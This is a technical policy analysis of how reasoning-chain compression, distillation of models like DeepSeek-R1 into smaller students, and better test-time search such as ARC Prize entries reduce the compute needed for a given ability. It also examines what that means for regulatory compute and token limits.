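Lorup tried asking the model for its answer at intervals and stopping its reasoning after three matching answers. On his hard problems, this cut tokens by 55%, but accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points because the model often repeats an answer that it later corrects.

In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) trained models to recognise when to stop reasoning. They collected complete reasoning chains and asked the model for its answer at many points in each. In one chain, the answer reached the correct 107 degrees, changed to 106 and later returned to 107. They marked only the points after the last change as good places to stop, and trained the model to end its reasoning there. A second part of the training kept the rest of the model's behaviour close to the original.

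On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B went from 4,829 tokens per answer to 2,904, or 40% fewer, while its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. Simply capping the original model at 4,096 tokens lowered accuracy much further, to 87.7%, at an average of 3,115 tokens.

A regulator who tested a cap only on the original model would therefore overestimate how much ability the cap removes. One training run took about 56 minutes on a single H100 chip, so anyone with the model's weights could afford it. The retrained model would still exceed 4,096 tokens on some problems, so a cap at that level would still have some effect.

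Fewer tokens do not always mean less machine time. When Brown and colleagues ran one problem at a time, the median time fell from 13.3 seconds to 7.7. When they ran 32 at once, as a provider might, the total time for 100 problems fell only 7%, from 324 seconds to 302. A rule that measured compute in GPU-hours would reflect little of the saving in tokens.

A model can respond faster while using more computation. In *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026) let a model draft its answer while it is still reasoning and check the draft afterwards. Users wait up to 24.1% less, but the method takes extra computation, and the model discards the parts of the draft that fail the check. A limit on the tokens a user receives would not count those parts.

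### Matching effort to difficulty

The FrontierMath comparison depends on an effort setting, because GPT-5.2 needed only its low setting. Developers can also train a model to choose how long to think, for example by penalizing length more on problems it solves more often. Nohara and colleagues tested such a reward, called ALP, which deducts an amount per token proportional to the share of attempts that succeed. With eight attempts per problem, the penalty per token is eight times as large for a problem the model solves every time as for one it solves once.

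*When2Think* (2026) reports a model that adapts its effort in this general way. On AIME 2024 it used 27.9% fewer tokens, or 3,959 per problem, while accuracy rose from 46% to 56%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three. *e1* (2025) instead describes training that lets the user set effort as a percentage. At maximum effort, its largest model, with 32 billion parameters, used 3.7 times fewer tokens on MATH-500 than the original but scored three points lower.

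### What happens on hard problems

Token savings are usually smaller on tasks near the limit of what models can do, which a regulator is likely to care about. The table gives the reduction in tokens for three of the methods above. MMLU-Pro contains general knowledge and reasoning questions, OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Method | Easier problems | Harder problems |
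|---|---|---|
| Length penalty (Arora and Zanette) | about 50% on GSM8K | 16% on AIME 2024 |
| Shortest correct solutions (Lorup) | 36% on MMLU-Pro | 20% on competition mathematics |
| Learned stopping (Brown and colleagues) | 43% on GSM8K | 36% on OlympiadBench, 13% on GPQA-Diamond |

A 50% saving brings a task within a compute limit if the task previously needed up to twice what the limit allows. A saving of 16% to 20% is enough only for tasks that needed up to about 1.2 times the limit.

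Other experiments also mostly found less compression on harder problems. *ConPress* (2026) found much less compression on AIME 2025 than on MATH-500. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), chains on easy problems shrank and stayed short, while the longest chains on difficult problems remained close to the maximum length. But the method in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) achieved its largest reduction on the hardest of three test sets, and *ExpThink* (2026) still saved about 4,740 tokens per answer on the top difficulty level of MATH-500.

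Studies also disagree about how much of the reasoning on hard problems is surplus. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) found that answers to AIME and GPQA questions typically became stable only about 90% of the way through the chain, which leaves little to cut. On MATH-500, they became stable at about 80%. Brown and colleagues reported a median of 21% on the same benchmark, for chains where Qwen3-4B reached a lasting correct answer early. Newer models may write more after they have the answer, in which case the room for shortening depends on the model as much as on the problem.

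Shorter reasoning chains can reduce accuracy on the hardest problems, and a test with a low token limit can miss the loss. When Lorup stopped both models at 32,000 tokens, they did equally well on 1,276 hard problems. When he let unfinished chains run to 80,000 tokens, the concise model solved 25 fewer problems than the original, 15 of them in competition mathematics. The statistical uncertainty is wide, from 1 to 49 fewer problems, but the result suggests that the original model's longest chains helped it solve some problems.

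Token savings also carry over to new subjects more reliably than accuracy does. Brown and colleagues trained on attempts at only 50 mathematics problems, then tested on other benchmarks without adjusting anything. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on OlympiadBench but fell by 2.6 points on AMC23, another mathematics competition, and by 3.7 on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems. A shorter chain on a new task therefore doesn't by itself show that the compute needed for a fixed ability has fallen.

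### Reasoning that leaves no tokens

Models can also do more of the work inside a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one token. Epoch AI points to this as another way that tasks that once required long reasoning chains can need far fewer tokens. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measured this ability in 14 models on 43 benchmarks by preventing them from writing any reasoning before their answers. It rated each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, used in a correct answer across eight attempts.

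GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half the questions with a difficulty of 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The difficulty at which models get about half the questions right has doubled roughly every 437 days, with a 95% interval of 341 to 571. People take about three minutes on questions of the difficulty GPT-5.5 reached, but *Think Fast* (2026), the full paper, gives an interval of 0.8 to 62 minutes. Some questions test factual recall, so part of the trend may be better memory. In an earlier test on easy mathematics problems, Redwood Research put Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes of human time, with a doubling time of nine months, but Claude had estimated how long people would need.

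A token limit would miss almost all of this reasoning. The FLOP used also depends on the size of the model. Suppose a model with 10 billion active parameters reads a question of 200 tokens and writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning, which takes 3.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. A model with 100 billion active parameters that reads the same question and answers with a single token uses slightly more, 4.0 × 10¹³ FLOP.

Epoch AI acknowledges that if answering in one pass requires larger models, it works against the trend towards less compute per pass. Making a model smaller can also lengthen its chains. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that pruning a model, which removes some of its parameters so that each token takes less compute, lengthened its reasoning by 15.5% on MATH-500 and 24.8% on AIME, where accuracy also fell by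 14 points. A pruning method designed to make the chains easier to shorten reduced them by about 3% on MATH-500 and barely changed their length on AIME.

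## Distilling reasoning into smaller models: DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

Shorter chains reduce the tokens per sample, while distillation mainly reduces the FLOP per token. A strong model (the teacher) writes worked solutions to many problems, and the developer trains a smaller model (the student) to reproduce the correct ones. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, and two of the students came within ten points of R1 on competition mathematics. They saved much less compute than their size suggests, and the largest student uses nearly twice as much compute per token as R1. But by mid-2026, models with three or four billion active parameters scored well above R1's level in mathematics, probably with two to twelve times less compute per question.

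### The students of January 2025

To build the training set, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each problem several times and kept only the correct answers, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It checked most answers with fixed rules and used another of its models, V3, to judge some of the others against the known solution. It also removed solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation.

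DeepSeek then trained six existing open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, to imitate these 800,000 examples. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models, although it found that adding it raised their scores considerably.

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The students are dense, so they use every parameter for every token. The table counts two FLOP per active parameter.

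| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | FLOP per token | Compared with R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | – |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.9 times more |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 times less |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 times less |
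| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 times less |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 5.3 times less |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 25 times less |

The 32-billion-parameter student uses only 14% less FLOP per token than R1 and scores seven points lower on AIME. The 14-billion student uses 62% less and scores ten points lower, and the 7-billion student uses 81% less and scores 24 points lower. The 7-billion student is also 22 points behind R1 on GPQA-Diamond, but it is within five points on MATH-500. A regulator who measured erosion on MATH-500 alone would therefore overlook most of the loss and conclude that R1's ability now required about a fifth of the compute per token.

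### Saving memory or saving compute

The larger students mainly save memory. A computer running R1 must hold all 671 billion parameters, including the inactive ones, which takes about 1,340 GB at two bytes per parameter. The 32-billion-parameter student needs 64 GB and fits on a single H100 chip. Memory falls 21-fold, while FLOP per token barely changes. A FLOP limit would therefore constrain the two models almost equally, although far more people can run the student on their own hardware.

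Longer reasoning chains can cancel the FLOP a smaller model saves. R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per question on AIME 2025, according to The Decoder, which comes to 8.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter student would use as much compute as R1 if its chains were only 16% longer. The 14-billion student could write 2.6 times as many tokens as R1 before it used as much compute, and the 7-billion student 5.3 times as many.

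A small student can also make up for lost accuracy with more attempts, but this takes much more compute. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, more than R1 scored with one attempt. If the reasoning chains are equally long, those 64 attempts take about 12 times as much compute as R1's single attempt. Fewer attempts might be enough, but the paper gives results only for one and for 64. With 64 attempts, the smallest student scored 52.7%, less than the 7-billion-parameter student scored with one. On the same assumption about length, it used about 14 times as much compute as that single attempt.

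Distillation lowered the compute per task more clearly at ability levels somewhat below R1's. QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, 90.6% on MATH-500 and 54.5% on GPQA-Diamond. The 14-billion-parameter student beat it on all three tests with 2.3 times fewer FLOP per token. The 7-billion-parameter student used 4.6 times fewer and beat it on the two mathematics tests, but scored lower on GPQA-Diamond.

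DeepSeek also tested whether a model of the same size could reach these scores without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled version. The teacher's solutions therefore added about 26 points without increasing compute per token. DeepSeek expects that going beyond the current level of ability may still take larger base models and more reinforcement learning. If so, a limit on leading models would also delay the distilled models, because they need a stronger teacher first.

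### Models that pass R1 with a tenth of its active parameters

DeepSeek soon surpassed these results with R1-0528, its May 2025 update. According to DeepSeek's description of the model, the update raised the score on AIME 2025 from 70% to 87.5%, but the average reasoning chain grew from 12,000 tokens to 23,000. The architecture was unchanged, so compute per question roughly doubled.

DeepSeek then used the update as the teacher for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to figures reproduced in AI Toolbox's *DeepSeek R1*, the student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 67.3% before distillation to 76.3%. Its score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 62.0% to 61.1%. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B* reports that Artificial Analysis measured only 63.7% on AIME 2025, which would put the student below the original R1 even in mathematics.

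By 2026, still smaller models had done so. The table compares four of them with the original R1.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | FLOP per token, compared with R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 70% (2025) | 71.5% | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 85.7% (2025) | 76.1% | 9 times less |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion | 3.8 billion | 88.3% (2026) | 82.3% | 10 times less |
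| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | about 3 billion | – | 84.1% | 12 times less |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 3 billion | 94.3% (2026) | – | 12 times less |

Qwen3.5-4B is the smallest of these models by total size to beat R1 in both mathematics and science. Its scores come from an outside test, the *First-step Evaluation Report*, and Artificial Analysis found a similar 77% on GPQA-Diamond. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) lists the model as dense, meaning it uses all four billion parameters for each token. It scored 79.4% on the broader MMLU-Pro, below R1's 84.0%.

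The Gemma scores come from Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). For the larger Qwen model, the active parameter count comes from Alibaba Cloud, and the GPQA-Diamond score comes from Artificial Analysis, as cited in Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026).

VibeThinker-3B, a model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, shows how distillation has developed since R1. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from problems with trustworthy answers or program tests and rewrote them into new ones. Strong teacher models solved each problem several times, and the majority answer was taken as correct for the new problems. The researchers kept several different correct solutions to each problem so that the student would learn more than one approach.

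The team first trained the student on the whole set, then only on long solutions to hard problems. To select these, the team discarded solutions shorter than 5,000 tokens and problems that its earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model solved too often. After a stage of reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on its own best solutions from that stage.

Distillation explains only part of the improvement. VibeThinker-3B also had extensive reinforcement learning, and better training data probably helped all four models. For a compute limit, the cause matters less than the fact that models can now reach R1's scores with less compute than R1 uses.

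### Compute per question

Nobody seems to have published how many tokens these small models use per AIME question, so an estimate has to assume a chain length. The table uses R1's length, R1-0528's length and a very long chain of 60,000 tokens, which is close to the 64,000-token window used for VibeThinker-3B's reinforcement learning.

| Assumed tokens per question | Qwen3.5-4B | Fall from R1 | VibeThinker-3B | Fall from R1 |
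|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 9.6 × 10¹³ FLOP | 9-fold | 7.2 × 10¹³ FLOP | 12-fold |
| 23,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 5-fold | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 6-fold |
| 60,000 | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1.9-fold | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 2.5-fold |

A fall of 2.5 to 12 times over the 17 months between R1 and VibeThinker-3B is equivalent to roughly two to six times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the dollar cost of a given ability falls very roughly five to ten times a year. Dollar cost should fall faster because it reflects cheaper hardware as well as fewer FLOP.

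The table probably understates the fall in one respect, because both models score far above R1's 70%, and a user who needed only R1's level could use shorter reasoning chains. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 81.7% on GPQA-Diamond with its reasoning mode switched off, according to Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)*. That is more than ten points above R1 with reasoning, although a model in this mode may still work through steps in its visible answer.

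Attention has the opposite effect. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the computation for one token as approximately:

FLOP per token = 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × attention width × tokens so far

In a dense model with seven billion parameters, 30 layers and an attention width of 4,000, the parameters account for 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. After 12,000 tokens, attention adds 2.9 × 10⁹ FLOP, or about a fifth as much. After 60,000 tokens, it adds as much as the parameters. Attention's share is usually larger in small models, so on very long chains most of the saving in the bottom row could disappear. Newer designs reduce the compute attention needs. In most layers of Gemma 4, for example, attention covers only nearby tokens.

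Google says its smallest Gemma 4 model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, roughly matches the older 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But Gemma 4 writes a reasoning chain before answering, and Gemma 3 does not. If the chain makes the output more than about 12 times longer, the smaller model uses more compute per task than the older one.

If a regulator had set a limit in January 2025 at half of what R1 used on an AIME question, the limit would have been either 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP or 6,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B would stay under the FLOP limit with chains of up to 55,000 tokens, but it would stay under the token limit only if its chains were less than half as long as R1's. Distillation therefore erodes a FLOP limit first. By contrast, GPT-5.2's shorter chains on FrontierMath certainly stayed under the token limit, but may not have stayed under a FLOP limit.

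Converting tokens into FLOP is also becoming harder. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash activates 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B*. A regulator would need separate counts of input and output tokens to estimate the compute for one task.

Developers still have to choose between saving memory and saving compute. Gemma 4 12B needs 24 GB of memory, less than half as much as the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version, but it uses about three times as many FLOP per token. Google also supplies versions that store each parameter in fewer bits. These reduce the two models to 7.65 GB and 16.2 GB, small enough for many personal computers, without changing the FLOP count.

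### Brittleness and fresh problems

Epoch AI expects costs to keep falling, but thinks heavily distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, the compute needed for real work has fallen less than benchmark results suggest. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) reports that the many attempts to replicate R1's distillation focused on mathematics, code and reasoning benchmarks.

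*aiXamine* (2026) argues that R1's students become overconfident in one continuation, so a small change in the question can produce a very different answer. This possible explanation for their brittleness is theoretical. Many newer methods add a stage that R1's students did not have, in which the student writes its own solutions and the developer adjusts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The argument would apply less to models trained this way.

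Newer exams provide a rough test of whether the distilled models' scores carry over to new problems. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three models that other groups built on R1's distilled models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. These three scored 14 to 18 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, with one falling from 69.8% to 52.3%. R1 itself fell by about ten points. The smaller models lost more, but on a 30-problem exam the difference is one or two problems.

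Outside these exams the evidence is thinner. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, gives one illustrative question on which R1 finds the unstated assumption in an argument and its 7-billion-parameter student misses it. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models declined to answer only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended. Anyone relying on such a model would have to check its answers, which might take more compute.

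The 2026 models' skill in mathematics and programming is probably real, at least on problems with checkable answers, because they do well on problems too new for them to have memorised easily. The 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 88.3% on AIME 2026. Its initial training data ends in January 2025, about a year before that exam, although later training stages may have used newer material. VibeThinker-3B passed 96.1% of its submissions to LeetCode contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, according to its developers.

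Xu and colleagues suggest that this kind of reasoning compresses well because a model can reuse the same few operations, such as searching for a solution and correcting errors, whereas each fact it stores takes up more space. They say that VibeThinker-3B still trails larger models on GPQA-Diamond, and they do not claim that it can replace them. If they are right, a limit aimed at mathematical reasoning would erode sooner than one aimed at tasks that need broad scientific knowledge.

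### Agentic tasks and a possible minimum size

Epoch AI also thinks there is probably a size below which no amount of distillation gives a model strong general agentic ability, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks with tools. Google's results partly fit this idea. Terminal Bench Hard tests models on difficult command-line tasks, and Tau2 tests them on simulated customer service.

| Gemma 4 version | Active parameters | GPQA-Diamond | Tau2, retail | Terminal Bench Hard |
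|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | 31 billion | 84.3% | 86.4% | 36.0% |
| 12B | 12 billion | 78.8% | 77.6% | 18.0% |
| 26B-A4B | 3.8 billion | 82.3% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| E4B | 4.5 billion | 58.6% | 67.1% | 8.0% |
| E2B | 2.3 billion | 43.4% | 34.6% | 3.0% |

The 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version uses one-eighth as many FLOP per token as the 31-billion-parameter version. It scores two points lower on GPQA-Diamond and one point lower on retail customer service, but succeeds on fewer than half as many Terminal Bench Hard tasks. A regulator who tracked erosion with science questions would therefore greatly overestimate how much the compute needed for command-line work had fallen.

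The eight-billion-parameter model distilled from R1-0528 shows an even wider gap. Dataconomy lists it at 93.2% on MATH-500 and 1.5% on Terminal Bench Hard. Size may not be the main reason. DeepSeek acknowledged that the original R1 was worse than V3 at calling tools and at multi-turn conversations, and a student model cannot learn skills from its teacher's solutions if those solutions do not contain them.

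For plain reasoning, there seems to be a minimum model size for a given method. In *Stratos* (2025), student models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters missed the target accuracy in mathematics even after distillation. The minimum is harder to locate for agentic work. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with about three billion active parameters and its reasoning mode off, scored 25.8% on Terminal Bench Hard, well above the Gemma version with 3.8 billion. Different organisations published the two scores, so the exact gap is uncertain. Newer training has also improved results at small sizes. Gemma 3 27B scored 4.0% on the same test, half the score of the Gemma 4 version with 4.5 billion effective parameters.

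## Better search under a fixed budget: the ARC Prize contest

Distillation reduces the compute needed for each attempt at a task, while better search reduces the number of attempts. The ARC Prize contest has tested search under a compute limit by requiring entrants' programs to solve ARC puzzles on hardware that the organisers choose. The change in winning scores from year to year therefore shows how much more a roughly fixed amount of compute can do. The winning entry of 2024 scored 2.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and the best entry of 2025 scored 24%, at about $0.20 per puzzle.

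### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The simplest form of search is best-of-N sampling. A model makes N attempts at a task, and a checker picks out a correct one if there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts for a 90% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
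|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 20% | 11 | 21 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 |

For small *p*, a 90% chance of success takes about 2.3/*p* attempts, so making each attempt five times as likely to succeed cuts the number of attempts needed about fivefold. The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the first section uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per attempt, so a cap of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP allows 50 attempts. Under that cap, raising *p* from 1% to 5% raises the model's chance of solving the task from about 40% to about 92%.

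The formula is optimistic in two ways. It assumes every task is equally hard, but a 5% average may come from a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, and then no number of attempts would solve more than half of them. It also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. Without a checker, a user can take the most common answer, but this works only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one.

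The examples in an ARC puzzle provide a partial check on any program meant to capture the hidden rule. The program should turn each example input into its known output, and a computer can test that with very little compute. Some programs pass by luck and fail on the new grid, but the contest accepts two answers per grid.

### The limit and the scores

The contest runs on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants submit code that runs without internet access, so it cannot call a commercial model. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) gives that year's limit as 12 hours on one Nvidia P100 chip for 100 puzzles, or about $10 of computing time. For 2025, ARC Prize switched to four L4 chips for 120 puzzles. Its rules page, *ARC Prize 2025*, values that computing time at about $50.

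| Contest | Test set | Hardware | Budget per puzzle | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | – | – | 20% |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | – | – | 33% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | one P100 | $0.10 | 55.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | four L4s | $0.42 | 24.0% |

The 55.5% came from a team called MindsAI, which kept its code private and so could not win a prize. The official winner, the ARChitects, scored 53.5%. ARC Prize scheduled the 2026 results for 4 December, and no winning score on ARC-AGI-2 seems to be public yet. The hardware may differ again, since ARC Prize reserves the strongest chip on offer for a separate ARC-AGI-3 track, according to its documentation.

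The scores up to 2024 come from the same 100 private puzzles, but part of the rise may be overfitting. Over the years, the organisers reported about 10,000 scores on those puzzles to entrants, and each score revealed a little about what works on them.

In 2025 both the test set and the budget changed. ARC Prize says the compute doubled, although its dollar value rose fivefold. The new puzzles matter much more. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the 2020 winner scored 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, while the 2024 winner scored 56.0% and 2.5%. They treat any score below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise. The apparent drop from 55.5% to 24% is therefore a rise from almost nothing to 24% on the new puzzles, with about twice the compute.

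If a P100 performs at most 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, the contest's 12-hour limit allows at most 8.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per puzzle, and real programs achieve only part of that. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026, used an estimated 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per puzzle, less than a quarter of the maximum. Its score is on the semi-private puzzles, but these seem about as hard as the private ones, since the ARChitects' entry scored 56.0% on one set and 53.5% on the other.

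In under two years, the score achieved with the same amount of arithmetic rose from 55.5% to 89%. The contest's rules would still have excluded V4 Flash, because its 284 billion parameters do not fit in a P100's memory. A hardware rule limits memory as well as compute, and in this case the memory limit would have remained effective for longer.

In 2024, ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a $10,000 limit, about 1,000 times the Kaggle budget. Its top score during the contest was 53.6%, nearly the same as the top Kaggle score. Chollet and colleagues concluded that better algorithms matter a great deal and that massive compute may not be necessary. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two leaderboards used different puzzles, the top entries used different methods, and nobody knows what the Kaggle winner would have scored with 1,000 times the compute.

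### From brute force to guided search

The winning entry in 2020 used brute force. It combined hand-written grid operations into programs and tried them on the examples. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs but 100 million four-step ones. Brute force was enough for part of ARC-AGI-1, where most puzzles need only one or two reasoning steps according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), but many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles chain several rules together.

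A language model can guide the search by proposing plausible programs first. If it narrowed each of four steps to five likely operations, 625 programs would remain. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples and had the model debug the most promising failures. He scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles.

Chollet and colleagues estimated that this approach would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. In the same month, o3-preview passed 85% with 1,024 much longer samples per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues had already concluded that a score could no longer be attributed to a method alone, only to a method with a given compute budget. For a regulator, it matters more that a compute limit corresponds to a level of ability only for a given method.

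The winners in 2024 and 2025 relied on test-time training. Before answering each puzzle, their programs briefly trained the model on that puzzle's examples and on altered copies of them. The adapted model then predicted the output grid directly. In 2024, no system that predicted grids directly without this step scored above 11%.

Test-time training can fall outside the usual legal limits on both training and inference. If a statute defines inference as running a trained model, the training done for each puzzle doesn't count towards a per-task limit, and it is far too small to reach any training threshold. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* describes an extreme case, CompressARC, which starts from a random network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes using an ordinary graphics card. Nearly all its computation is training, and it scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1.

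### Refinement loops

The technical report calls the refinement loop the central theme of 2025. A loop starts with a rough solution to one task and repeatedly improves it, using feedback on how good the current version is. Two entries by Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang show how this works with programs.

The language model reads the example pairs and proposes many candidate rules, which Berman's system writes in English and Pang's in Python. Each system applies the candidates to the example inputs, compares the results with the known outputs, and uses the comparisons to guide the next round of proposals. It repeats this cycle until a candidate gets every example right, then applies that candidate to the new grid.

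Pang's system also builds a library of useful program pieces as it works. If it reuses pieces from earlier puzzles, some of the compute behind a hard puzzle's solution went into easier ones, and a per-task count would leave it out. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists Pang's system at 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 for an estimated $2.56 per puzzle, and Berman's at 79.6%. The cheaper o3-preview run scored similarly and cost $26 per puzzle by ARC Prize's current estimate, or about $200 by an earlier one.

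Loops can also refine an answer directly. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters, stores a draft answer and working notes as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Poetiq built a system that calls commercial models in a loop. According to The Decoder, the model writes code for a puzzle, and the system runs the code, checks it and fixes its errors, then combines several independent runs into a final answer. On ARC-AGI-2, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

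That is 38 times the cost. If the money had bought 38 independent attempts, each with a 31% chance and a perfect checker, the formula would predict success on practically every puzzle. The actual score was 54%, so this model had almost no chance on many puzzles however often it tried, or wrong programs passed the checks on the examples. Within weeks, the next model, the ordinary GPT-5.2, scored 52.9% for $1.90 without any such loop. Search had given users about the same ability slightly earlier, at 16 times the price.

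A stronger model can also make the loop cheaper. Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, for under $8 per puzzle. The company thinks this setting costs less per puzzle than the one below it because the model reaches correct answers sooner. Longer reasoning chains may reduce the total compute for a task if they save enough rounds.

ARC Prize (2025) expects general versions of these loops to become part of commercial products. Only the provider could then count the attempts, which may already be true of GPT-5.2 Pro.

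### Giving each task its own budget

Search can waste a lot of compute on easy tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed a way to divide a fixed budget among questions. The model answers each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and takes a majority vote. The method puts a price λ on each sample and chooses, for every question, the number of samples that maximises:

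net value = expected accuracy − λ × number of samples

A higher price means fewer samples overall, so the researchers adjust λ until the average matches the budget. A hypothetical example with λ = 0.03 gives these accuracies, with net values in brackets:

| Question | 1 sample | 4 samples | 8 samples | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% (0.94) | 99% (0.87) | 99% (0.75) | 1 |
| Medium | 45% (0.42) | 62% (0.50) | 78% (0.54) | 8 |
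| Nearly hopeless | 2% (−0.01) | 2% (−0.10) | 3% (−0.21) | 1 |

This takes ten samples in total and gives an average accuracy of 59%. Four samples for every question would take twelve and give 54%.

In practice, nobody knows these accuracies in advance. Zhai and colleagues measured them on a training set by collecting 48 answers per question, then trained a small classifier to predict the best number of samples from easily computed features such as question length. As in the table, the classifier assigned one sample to easy and intractable questions and more to questions of medium difficulty.

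On competition mathematics problems from the MATH set, DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.2% when this method assigned an average of two samples per question, and 51.7% when every question got two samples. Two other models gained four to five points. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because a vote between two different answers is a tie, and giving every question two samples did no better than giving each one. Assigning budgets at random is a fairer baseline. It scored 53.4% with an average of about three samples, while the adaptive method scored 57.5% with slightly fewer.

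Snell and colleagues argued more broadly in 2024 that allocating inference compute well can improve results more than adding parameters does, according to Zhai and colleagues' summary of that work.

Adaptive allocation affects limits differently from the other efficiency gains because it lowers the average compute needed for a given overall accuracy by using more compute on some tasks. It would therefore erode a limit on a company's total inference, but a per-task cap of, say, four samples would prevent those tasks from getting the extra compute the method depends on.

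### Training in place of search

Extra training can reduce the search needed on each task. Andy Jones studied this trade-off in 2021 with the board game Hex, in which a program that has trained for longer needs less search to play equally well. The best-of-N formula gives a rough estimate of when extra training lowers total compute. For the hypothetical model above, raising *p* from 1% to 5% saves 185 attempts per task, or 1.85 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the extra training takes 10²³ FLOP, the total savings exceed that after about 54,000 tasks.

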